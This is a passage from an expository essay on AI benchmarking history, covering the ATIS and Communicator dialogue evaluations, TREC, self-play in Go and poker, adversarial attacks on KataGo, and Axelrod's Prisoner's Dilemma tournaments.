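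The first trial, in June 1990, used typed input and only class A queries. Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues report in *Beyond Class A* that systems generally got 50–60% of these right. Since class A made up about 60% of the data, the systems handled only 30–40% of what people asked. Later tests added class D, but class X never counted towards the score. Class X included unintelligible and off-topic remarks, which no system could reasonably answer, but also replies that made sense only as answers to the computer's questions, which are a normal part of conversation.

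### What counted as a correct answer

Each query in classes A and D had a minimal and a maximal reference answer. A system's answer had to contain everything in the minimal answer and nothing beyond the maximal one. Allen (1992) explains why both limits were necessary in *Session I*, the introduction to a workshop session on evaluation. If someone asks for the fares from Boston to San Francisco, a list of prices might be "correct" but would be no help without the flights they belong to. Without an upper limit, a system could score best by listing everything related to the query, or even the entire database.

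Some questions were too vague for a single reference answer, so participants wrote a rulebook that fixed the meaning of terms such as "mid-afternoon" and "red-eye flight". The rulebook was only about ten pages long but covered issues from some 10,000 queries. Hirschman and colleagues credit the clear, well-documented procedure with enabling two new groups to join the November 1992 test.

The comparison still produced scoring errors. If a system misrecognized "Tuesday" as "Wednesday" and every flight ran daily, its answer would count as correct, even if the traveller could see that it was for the wrong day. Partly correct answers also received no credit.

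The overall score was a weighted error:

weighted error = percentage unanswered + 2 × percentage answered wrongly.

Suppose one program answers 80 of 100 queries correctly and 20 wrongly, while another answers 70 correctly and does not answer the other 30. The first has a weighted error of 40% and the second 30%, so the program with fewer correct answers ranks higher. If a guess has probability p of being right, guessing adds an average of 2(1 − p) to the weighted error count, and not answering adds 1. A program should therefore guess only if p is more than one half.

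The organisers chose this weight because they believed that wrong answers could be worse than none in some applications. In a later experiment with one system, users noticed 90% of its errors before making their next query. The experimenters estimated that for this system a wrong answer should count 1.25 times as much as no answer, rather than twice as much. With that weight, guessing is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. The official score therefore discouraged guesses with a 20–50% chance of being right, even though they would on average have helped this system's users.

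### How the test handled conversation

A traveller who asks "What about Continental 1295?" may want a fare, but only the previous question makes this clear. In 1990, Hirschman and colleagues proposed that after each turn the scorer should give the system the original question and the answer the traveller had seen, which would let a system recover from a mistake before the next question. By the test reported in early 1992, systems had to process whole conversations in order, without being told which queries depended on context.

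This still did not test whether a system could hold a conversation. A recording contains only one of the many ways the conversation could have gone. If a traveller asks for flights to Dallas without naming a departure city, one program might ask for the city, and another might show every flight to Dallas. The traveller would respond differently to each, but the next line of the recording is always the same. Allen concluded that such a test could at best measure a system's ability to follow an existing dialogue, not to take part in one.

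Price and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with this problem. The first was to require every system to give the same responses, but participants thought this would stifle experiments. The second was to have systems adjust to whatever the original traveller had been shown, which some groups considered too much work. The participants chose the third, which was to exclude interactive dialogue from the common test.

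Bates and Ayuso (1991), in *A Proposal for Incremental Dialogue Evaluation*, compared dialogue with chess. Both involve taking turns and offer a huge number of possible continuations. But "conversation is cooperative, but a game is competitive", they wrote, and the goal of a conversation is less clear than checkmate. They said judging a system by its ability to reproduce a recorded dialogue was like asking one chess expert to reproduce every move another had made in a past game.

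Chess tournaments avoid this problem because they score only the result, however the players reach it. Researchers could score a travel dialogue the same way, by checking whether the traveller found the right flight, but every test would require a new conversation with a real person, whereas a chess program can play another program. The difficulty comes from needing people, so a competitive test against human opponents would have it too.

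### What the test did to dialogue research

Price and colleagues warned that the ATIS score might penalise cooperation, and gave these examples.

| Traveller's request | System's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flights from Boston to Dallas tomorrow on a wide-body aircraft | Says that it understood only part of the request, and shows all of tomorrow's flights from Boston to Dallas | Could count as wrong |
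| Flights to Boston arriving before 7 a.m. | Shows early flights to Boston from every city | Usually correct |
| Flights to Boston arriving before 7 a.m. | Asks where the traveller is leaving from | Cannot be evaluated |

The first response is honest and useful, and the last is what a good travel agent might say. Hirschman and colleagues explain that the scorer automatically marked any question a system asked during a test as wrong, since only database answers could be correct. The weighted formula therefore penalized a clarifying question twice as heavily as giving no answer.

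Participants thought this influenced their research. Price and colleagues say that the demand for a single automatic score encouraged developers to adopt strategies that maximised it. Hirschman and colleagues go further, writing that the evaluation "actively discourages experimentation with mixed initiative", or dialogue in which either the person or the computer can take the lead. Many of these authors had helped to design or run the test, so they knew it well and had little reason to disparage it. But they were also arguing for new evaluations, and they did not count the dialogue projects that groups had abandoned or never begun.

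Some more direct evidence comes from Hirschman and colleagues, who report that several groups' demonstration systems had begun to diverge from the versions they entered in the benchmark, partly because using a system and producing reference answers had different requirements. The same researchers, with the same subject and funding, built different systems for users and for the benchmark, which is strong evidence that the scoring affected their designs. It also shows that the groups had not given up on interaction.

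Bates and Ayuso suggested two less demanding improvements. One was to give systems 15 opening questions, each with ten possible follow-ups, and count how many follow-ups they could handle. This would test a wider range of conversations while keeping scoring automatic. The other was to give credit for reasonable answers that admitted uncertainty, but human judges would almost certainly have to decide what was reasonable.

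Price and colleagues wanted each volunteer to try more than one system, so that differences between people would not distort the comparison. They planned to compare a system from the research institute SRI, one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a hybrid of the two. Problems with licences, hardware and software reduced this to two systems at one site with 12 volunteers. They remarked that the evaluation had turned into an exercise in sharing software.

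In a larger trial in October 1992, five groups each recruited eight people to attempt four travel problems, for a total of 160 attempts. Evaluators read the records and judged whether each response was correct or appropriate, and any two of them agreed about 90% of the time. Reviewing one attempt took 5–15 minutes, so a single evaluator would need roughly 13 to 40 hours for all 160. This was slower than an automatic test but manageable for a research programme. Making the comparison fair was harder, because each group had recruited its own volunteers and some of them did not follow the instructions.

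### Scoring whole conversations

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to score complete conversations without prescribing what either party should say. Their method first lists the information that the traveller and the system need to exchange, such as the departure city and the train time. It then measures success with the kappa coefficient:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

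P(A) is the proportion of details conveyed correctly, and P(E) is the proportion expected by chance. In the paper's invented example, Agent A checks each detail explicitly and gets 79.5% right, while Agent B checks them indirectly and gets 59% right. P(E) is 7.9%, so Agent A's kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or about 0.78, and Agent B's is about 0.56.

Agent A is more accurate, but its conversations are longer and contain more corrections. To decide how much this matters, the researchers ask users how satisfied they were and use regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best predict their ratings. In a smaller invented sample, the result is

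performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs).

Here N is the number of standard deviations above the average, and repairs are the utterances used to correct misunderstandings. Agent A gains about 0.10 for its above-average success and loses about 0.54 for its many repairs, for a total of −0.44. Agent B's total is +0.44. Agent B therefore scores higher despite being less accurate, although with only 16 users the difference is not statistically significant.

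Once researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction without asking any more users. Scoring then takes much less work, but the predictions are only as good as the weights, and Walker and colleagues warned against applying weights from one task to another without further tests. Their measure of success also gave no extra credit for suggesting a faster train or volunteering useful information. They noted that researchers had proposed many cooperative dialogue strategies since the early 1980s but had tested very few of them for any measurable benefit.

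DARPA paid for a large test of whole conversations in its Communicator programme. People telephoned competing systems to plan trips using live travel data, and some trips in 2001 involved several cities, hotels and rental cars. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) reports on the test's two rounds.

| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems** | 9 | 8 |
| **Conversations** | 662 | 1,242 |
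| **Length of the test** | 9 days | 6 months |
| **Strongest predictor of satisfaction** | Completing the task (weight 0.43) | Time taken (weight −0.44) |
| **Variation in satisfaction explained** | 38% | 27% |

Small changes to the test affected how people talked. In 2000 the volunteers received their travel plans as written tables, and many read the entries aloud when the system asked for them. In 2001 the organisers used recorded descriptions instead to encourage more natural speech. They also let people use one system over a long period, which was more realistic but made the two years harder to compare.

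The PARADISE models left most of the variation in satisfaction unexplained, and the most important factor changed from one year to the next. The formula is therefore a weak proxy for a particular caller's satisfaction, though averages over many calls may be more reliable. The method didn't become a lasting standard, and according to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of evaluation methods, it now serves mainly as a baseline for newer techniques.

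The systems did improve at conversation, however. Callers completed more of their simple round trips in 2001 than in 2000. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002) found that word errors reduced task completion only about half as much in 2001 as in 2000, and attributed this to better strategies for finishing a task despite misunderstandings. Such strategies had not counted towards the ATIS score. The improvement fits the idea that researchers work on cooperation when a test rewards it, but DARPA had also made conversation the programme's explicit goal and paid for the work, including the inconvenient test.

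### Cooperation between research groups

Shared tasks can make researchers cooperate even while they compete. Price described the speech programme as an environment of "competitive cooperation", and the ATIS groups divided the work of collecting data. By 1993, five of them had jointly produced about 14,000 recorded queries for everyone to use.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which DARPA and NIST started in 1992, emphasised this cooperation more. Participants build systems that search the same collection of documents for the same topics. TREC's organisers present it as a workshop rather than a contest, and its rules forbid participants from using their results in advertising.

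TREC's scoring method also depends on cooperation. Nobody can read every document in a large collection for every topic, so the organisers combine the highest-ranked documents from the participants' systems and have people judge which are relevant. A group with an unusual method can help everyone by finding relevant documents that the other systems missed. TREC still produces scores that people can rank, but the groups also help create a set of judgements that none of them could easily have made alone. Later researchers can reuse these judgements to score new systems automatically.

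The Netflix Prize, which began in 2006, emphasized winning much more. As Orr and Kang recount, the company released 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its predictions by 10%. About 40,000 teams took part, and a public leaderboard showed their progress. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. By then the company had also moved into streaming and cared more about what people watched than how they rated it.

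TREC and the Netflix Prize both relied on shared data and comparable scores, so such scores alone do not make researchers treat each other as rivals. Prizes, publicity and the organisers' rules strongly affect whether they do.

### Do benchmarks determine what researchers study?

Orr and Kang trace competitive benchmarking back to the early 1960s, when W. H. Highleyman of Bell Laboratories shared a set of 1,800 handwritten letters and digits. One published method had recognised 78.4% of characters in its inventors' own test but only 19.6% of Highleyman's. Several laboratories asked for copies of the data even though there was no prize or government programme. Because they were already working on character recognition, this shows that a convenient dataset can change how researchers test their methods, but not that it can draw them to a new subject.

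The revival of speech research is a more dramatic change, but its cause is harder to isolate because Wayne introduced new money and a new test at about the same time. DARPA wanted speech technology, and the test helped to defend spending on it. Sceptics might have blocked the funding without the test's scores, so the scores may have been necessary for the revival. But that would explain why the funding survived, not why DARPA chose speech. Orr and Kang also report that some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding, which suggests that the tests themselves were attractive, although these laboratories too may already have been working on speech.

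In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson use interviews and computational analysis of AI research to argue that the US government's turn to benchmarking in the late 1980s replaced open-ended exploration with measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. This shift made it easier to recruit researchers and recognise progress. In their view, it also produced a research monoculture by discouraging alternatives to ever-larger deep learning models, which learn from data through many layers of simple calculations.

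Their history fits what happened in speech recognition, where small improvements on fixed tasks became the normal way to make progress. But faster computers, larger datasets and commercial investment also favoured deep learning, and no comparable AI field had all of these without benchmarks. The monoculture they describe is also mainly in methods. A field can use the same kind of model for everything and still apply it to both cooperative and competitive problems.

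The statistician David Donoho takes a much more favourable view in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). He argues that research speeds up when people share data and code and compete on common challenges, because anyone can then very easily reproduce a result and try to improve on it. The speech programme supports this. Before it, according to Pierce, researchers were not building on each other's work, and afterwards they improved their systems steadily for decades.

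Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist, replied in *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility* (2024) that the field ignores goals that don't allow such hill climbing (progress through many small, measurable improvements). If so, comparisons between fields with and without benchmarks may exaggerate the benefits of benchmarking. Researchers set up benchmarks where they expect measurable progress, so those fields might have advanced faster anyway. Some researchers make a related argument that AI safety needs other kinds of evaluation.

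Recht's claim is hard to test because goals that researchers ignore leave few papers or projects to count. ATIS is useful because its participants wrote down their goal, interactive problem solving, and then explained why they had left interaction out of the common test. They had chosen the topic for reasons other than easy scoring, but easy scoring helped determine which part of it counted as progress. For several years, that part was answering questions rather than holding a conversation.

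## Go and poker: winning as both test and training signal

The speech and travel tests needed people to talk, transcribe and judge, but a program can play a two-player game against a copy of itself without them, because the rules decide who won. The program can also learn from the result, so the same score serves for both testing and training. In the 2010s this helped researchers build programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker.

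Go and poker are convenient in different ways. A game of Go has a clear result, but Go is far too large for anyone to calculate the best strategy. In poker, luck makes results an unreliable measure of skill, but researchers could calculate how far a program was from perfect play, at least in a small enough version of the game. Go should therefore provide the clearest evidence if convenient scoring steered research, and poker should if convenient mathematics did.

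### A standard that does not depend on the opponent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it was hard to say what score a program deserved because so much depended on its partner. Two-player zero-sum games largely avoid this problem, as rock-paper-scissors shows. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. If a player chooses rock with probability r, paper with p and scissors with s, the player's average score is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These three numbers sum to zero, so the lowest can't be above zero, and it reaches zero only when r, p and s are all one third. Playing this way guarantees an average of zero, and the opponent can hold the player to zero by doing the same.

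John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' guarantees always meet like this. Let A be the table of the first player's payoffs, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose their strategies. The first player's average payoff is xᵀAy, and by the minimax theorem

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v.

The left side is the highest average that the first player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. The right side is the lowest average that the second player can hold the first player to. The number v is the value of the game, which is zero for rock-paper-scissors. A pair of strategies that achieves these guarantees is a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the players the same average payoffs.

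Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. Suppose a game has two equilibria, and each player has learned a different one. The first player's strategy guarantees at least v, and the second player's strategy allows at most v, so the result is exactly v and neither player can gain by switching. Neither needs to know which equilibrium the other learned. For the two drivers on the narrow road, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are also equilibria, but the drivers crash if each follows a different one.

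A computer can find these strategies by linear programming, a standard way of maximising a quantity subject to limits that are all simple weighted sums. For rock-paper-scissors, the problem is to make v as large as possible while

p − s ≥ v, s − r ≥ v, r − p ≥ v and r + p + s = 1,

with no probability below zero. Larger games need more inequalities, but the time to solve them grows only as a polynomial in the size of the table. Dafoe and colleagues had exactly these properties in mind when they suggested that tractability may explain the attention that such games received.

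The value of the game also lets researchers grade a strategy without choosing an opponent for it. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result falls below that value against the opponent best suited to beat it. For example, a program might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. It gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round against an opponent who always plays scissors, breaks even against one who always plays rock, and loses 0.25 against one who always plays paper. Its exploitability is therefore 0.25, while playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

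Match results can rank these two programs in the opposite order. If they enter a tournament with two programs that always play scissors, the rock-heavy program gains an average of 0.25 a round from each scissors player and breaks even with the one-third program, so on average it comes first. The one-third program doesn't win because it only breaks even with everyone, although it is the only entrant that no opponent can beat on average.

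### From human games to self-play in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 lines by 19, to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) attributed the game's difficulty for computers to the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of judging who is ahead. Chess programmers could start by counting pieces to judge who was ahead, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, nobody found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn to judge a position.

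DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers first trained it to imitate moves from 100,000 games between top amateurs. AlphaGo then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. During a match, it searched only the continuations that its networks rated promising. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

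AlphaGo Zero (2017) trained without the human games. It began with random moves and improved in cycles. In each cycle, the best version so far played against itself, and researchers trained a new version on those games. The new version then played the old one and replaced it if it won 55% of the time. Matches, normally used to compare finished programs, had become part of building one. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

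AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped the promotion match and updated a single network continuously. For each position, the network produces a set of move probabilities **p** and an estimate v of the result. A search then plays out possible continuations, and the share of attention it gives to each move forms a second, usually better, set of probabilities **π**. When the game ends, the rules supply the actual result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

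l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

Suppose the network estimated v = 0.2 and the player won. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and it shrinks if the network rates similar positions more highly in future. Suppose the network also gave two moves equal chances, while the search gave them 80% and 20%. The second term is then about 0.69, and would fall to about 0.50 if the network matched the search. The last term discourages extreme values of the network's internal settings, θ. A better network improves the next search, and the network then trains on those better results.

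After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each game.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| **Shogi** | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| **Go** | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. Silver and colleagues compare this selective search to the approach Shannon originally favoured. McCarthy and Schaeffer had complained that chess tournaments rewarded brute force, yet the same scoring rule now rewarded a much more selective program. Scoring by wins favours whichever method makes the best use of the available hardware, and by 2017 that was a large neural network on specialised chips.

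### What self-play supplies

Most learning systems need people to provide examples and correct answers, but self-play needs only the rules of the game. The program plays against a copy of itself, and the result of the game is the reward. The copy improves whenever the program does, so the program always has an opponent at its own level.

Computers did this work instead of people. AlphaZero's developers used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and only 64 to train the networks on them. Few laboratories had the resources to generate enough games to learn from, even though scoring each game took almost no computation.

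Only some of the advantages of self-play are specific to competition. A cooperative game with a shared score provides a reward just as easily, although a copy of the program is a misleading partner because it already shares the program's habits. Adjustable difficulty depends more on competition, because the game gets harder as an opponent improves but usually gets easier as a partner does.

### The developers' reasons

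In their AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues give technical reasons why Go suited their networks. The rules are the same everywhere on the board, a move consists of placing one stone, and every game ends in a win or a loss, which "may help neural network training". The developers themselves thus link a simple score to easier learning, but only as one of several advantages, and they next chose chess and shogi, which both allow draws.

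Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, told Fast Company in 2026 that games are "a microcosm of something important in real life" and that researchers can practise them many times. He also called Go "the Mount Everest of game AI", an appeal to its difficulty and fame. In *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), he writes that more than 200 million people watched the match against Lee and that DeepMind's real goal was to speed up scientific discovery.

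Two of his colleagues, Moufarek and Bolton (2026), come closest to the argument about convenience. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, they write that their earlier work showed AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training", but that "the real world doesn't come with scores and rule books". They also mention that Hassabis and many others at the company used to develop games. These recollections come from a company celebrating its successes, so they are better evidence of how the developers now explain their choices than of why they made them at the time. Still, the recollections make it hard to believe that anyone chose Go only because it was easy to score.

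### Regret and the poker programs

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a player holding a queen must act the same way whether the opponent has a king or a jack. Game theorists call a group of situations that look alike to a player an information set. A strategy gives the probability of each action, including bluffs, at every information set.

The obvious way to use linear programming is to make a table with a row for every possible plan, but the table soon becomes too large. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, give the example of Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, 288 information sets and more than 10^86 possible plans. In the 1990s, researchers found a more compact way to write the problem, but its memory use still grew with the square of the number of information sets. Heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player version of Texas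 hold'em with fixed bet sizes, has about 3 × 10^14 information sets.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced in 2007, reaches an approximate equilibrium through self-play. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by choosing differently. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock against paper scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so the player's regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the player chooses in proportion to regret, playing paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. The opponent does the same, and both keep a running total of their regret for each option.

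CFR keeps separate regret totals at each information set, weighted by how likely the cards and the opponent's actions were to lead there. Together, these totals limit the regret of the whole strategy, so the program never has to list complete plans, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of information sets. Over many rounds, average regret falls towards zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, since neither player could have done much better with any fixed alternative.

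The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 with heads-up limit hold'em as its first event. Bowling and colleagues write that dozens of research groups and hobbyists then took up the game, and they credit the competition with major advances in solving larger games. Like FERET, the competition shows that a shared task can attract people, but not that convenience decided the topic, since work on poker programs had begun decades earlier.

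Winning was not a very convenient score in poker, because luck decides many hands. Results are usually measured in thousandths of a big blind, the forced bet that sets the stakes, per hand. After 100,000 hands, the margin of error is still about plus or minus 31 of these units, larger than the gap between most of the leading programs. Researchers reduced the influence of luck by playing every deal twice, with the players' cards swapped the second time.

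Until 2011, nobody could calculate a program's exploitability for the full game in a reasonable time. When a new technique made this possible, researchers found that programs that barely beat each other could differ greatly in exploitability. The table compares later programs in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues essentially solved the game with the program Cepheus.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
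|---|---|---|
| **Hyperborean 2008** | 267 | 22.5 |
| **Hyperborean 2009** | 441 | 18.9 |
| **Hyperborean 2010** | 135 | 10.8 |
| **Hyperborean 2011** | 106 | 8.0 |
| **CFR-BR (2012)** | 37 | 9.2 |
| **Cepheus (2014)** | 0.986 | 0 |

The 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor did, but was much easier to exploit. Its developers had solved a simplified version of the game in separate pieces, which allowed more detail but removed the theoretical guarantee. Judged by match results alone, the program was an improvement. After the new technique arrived, developers could work to reduce exploitability directly, as the algorithm behind CFR-BR did. CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as the 2011 program, although it did no better against Cepheus.

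Bowling and colleagues considered the game essentially solved once a lifetime of play could not reveal a flaw. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years will play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. Multiplying by 1.64, for 95% confidence, gives a threshold of about 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand. Cepheus got below this threshold, to 0.986 thousandths, after 68.5 days on 200 computers. The calculation also showed that the value of the game to the dealer is roughly 88 to 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

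### What a third player changes

A simple game shows how a third player removes the guarantees, even though the game is still zero-sum. Three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, nobody gains or loses points. Otherwise, the odd one out gives one point to each of the others.

Everyone playing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing tails, because in either case anyone who switches loses two points. But if one player plays heads and the other two play tails, the first loses two points despite playing an equilibrium strategy. Equilibria are no longer interchangeable, so finding one isn't enough for a program to play safely.

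Two of the players can also work together. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average. But if two of them secretly agree to make the same choice, decided by a coin toss, the third will be the odd one out half the time and will lose one point a round on average, whatever strategy they use. The players' gains still add up to zero, but two of them now have a reason to cooperate. A measure of how well someone plays this game has to account for who might be cooperating with whom.

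Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned by self-play using a form of counterfactual regret minimization. With six players, this method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium strategy could lose. The evidence for Pluribus's strength was therefore the chips it won from particular opponents. Poker rules forbid collusion, so the contest did not test the cooperation that becomes possible with three or more players.

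### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Nobody can calculate exploitability in Go, but training an opponent to beat a particular program can establish a minimum for that program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The attacking program played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's internal settings.

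The first attack exploited the scoring rules. Under the computer Go rules KataGo used, stray enemy stones can stop an area from counting as territory, even if a human would consider those stones lost. The attacker left such stones on the board and tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. It trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

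They then trained a second attacker, which found a flaw in how KataGo played. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table gives this attacker's results against KataGo without the passing fix.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
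|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1,000 | 100% |
| **4,096** | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| **1 million** | 50 | 82% |
| **10 million** | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps of search, KataGo was much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps would take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. If the players take turns going first, the value of the game is zero by symmetry. With a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, a 97.3% win rate against KataGo would then put its exploitability at 0.946 or more, out of a maximum of 1.

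The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo gives each player a single rating, so it can't represent this kind of cycle. Some researchers had expected such cycles to be rare among very strong players, so KataGo's rating seemed a reasonable guide to its worst-case performance as well as its average.

One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one after receiving a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The comparison is rough, since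 the versions and conditions differed, but it suggests that KataGo's worst-case play can be far weaker than its ordinary play.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 search steps.

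Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender trained against them, over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

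| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on known attack positions, December 2023** | 512 | 91% |
| **The same program, different attacker** | 4,096 | 65% |
| **Training on more attack positions, May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **The same program, newly trained attacker** | 512 | 81% |
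| **Vision transformer** | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% attacker used a new trick, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The others all used variations on the ring. People can see that these are essentially the same, but the programs had to learn each one separately.

The defences did help. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps won 4% at 4,096 steps. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe. However, in August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie was still describing how to beat top Go programs by deliberately playing foolishly, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

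The vision transformer also failed, so KataGo's type of network is probably not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that always plays an opponent of its own strength and style may never see the strange positions that expose its mistakes. Idealised forms of self-play reach an equilibrium, but they require much more than training a network against its latest copy. CFR comes closer to the ideal but is difficult to apply to games as large as Go.

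So convenient scoring did not even produce reliable competitors in Go. Researchers could have scored reliability by counting the attackers' wins, and the attackers learned from wins and losses just as KataGo had. This test was less convenient because it required training a new opponent for each program, which for the ring attack took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. People had also used KataGo for about three years without finding the flaw, so its developers had little reason to run such a test.

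### Scores or mathematics?

Poker supports the mathematical explanation. Match results were noisy, and for years researchers could not calculate exploitability in the full game, but they persisted with a version that had a well-defined solution and methods for approaching it. Chips are just as easy to count at the larger tables where people often play, yet researchers concentrated first on two players and fixed bets, the smallest version that people play competitively. They later moved on to six players, so the lack of a guarantee only delayed this work.

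The explanation based on scoring fits Go better than the one based on theory. The minimax theorem applies to Go, but nobody can solve the linear program, and AlphaZero's developers reported match results rather than a bound on exploitability. A clear win or loss gave them both a training signal and a way to show progress. The theory still mattered indirectly, because it is the reason a strong opponent is a sensible test. Go's fame was probably a bigger reason for choosing it over other board games.

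DeepMind's later work suggests its developers valued the automatic signal more than the opponent. Hassabis describes AlphaProof as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. It combines AlphaZero's learning and search methods with language models to prove mathematical statements. A computer can check a formal proof as reliably as the result of a Go game, and no one has to lose for a proof to succeed. In 2026 the company also began research in EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players trade, fight, negotiate and form alliances. Moufarek and Bolton list cooperation and negotiation among the abilities they want to study there, although no single result of the game would measure them.

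Defenders of research on zero-sum games reply, with good reason in the case of poker, that its methods are useful elsewhere. Dafoe and colleagues, who want more work on cooperation, point out that CFR later improved programs for mixed-motive games. Bowling and colleagues add that versions of CFR have helped with decisions under uncertainty where there is no opponent, and might be useful in medicine.

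The guarantees do not carry over as easily as the methods. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every time a player cooperates, the regret for not defecting grows by one. Two players who minimise regret this way will therefore learn to defect, and each will get 1 point instead of the 3 they could have had by both cooperating. Neither will have any regret for defecting, because regret compares a player's choices only with that player's alternatives, not with what the two could have achieved together.

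## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments and robot football: early ways of scoring cooperation

Programs that minimise regret learn to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but researchers already had an easy way to score programs that did better. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a computer tournament for the game. The tournament needed no human judges, and cooperative programs took the top places. This is evidence against a strong form of the claim about benchmarks, that researchers neglected cooperation because they could not score it easily.

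### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted to learn how to play well in a setting that is partly competitive and partly cooperative. In each round, players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) describe the tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*. Fourteen researchers who had studied the game each submitted a program. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. The program with the highest total score won.

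The winner was the simplest entry, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with 600 for unbroken mutual cooperation and 276 for the random program. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they were not the first to defect, at least until the last few rounds.

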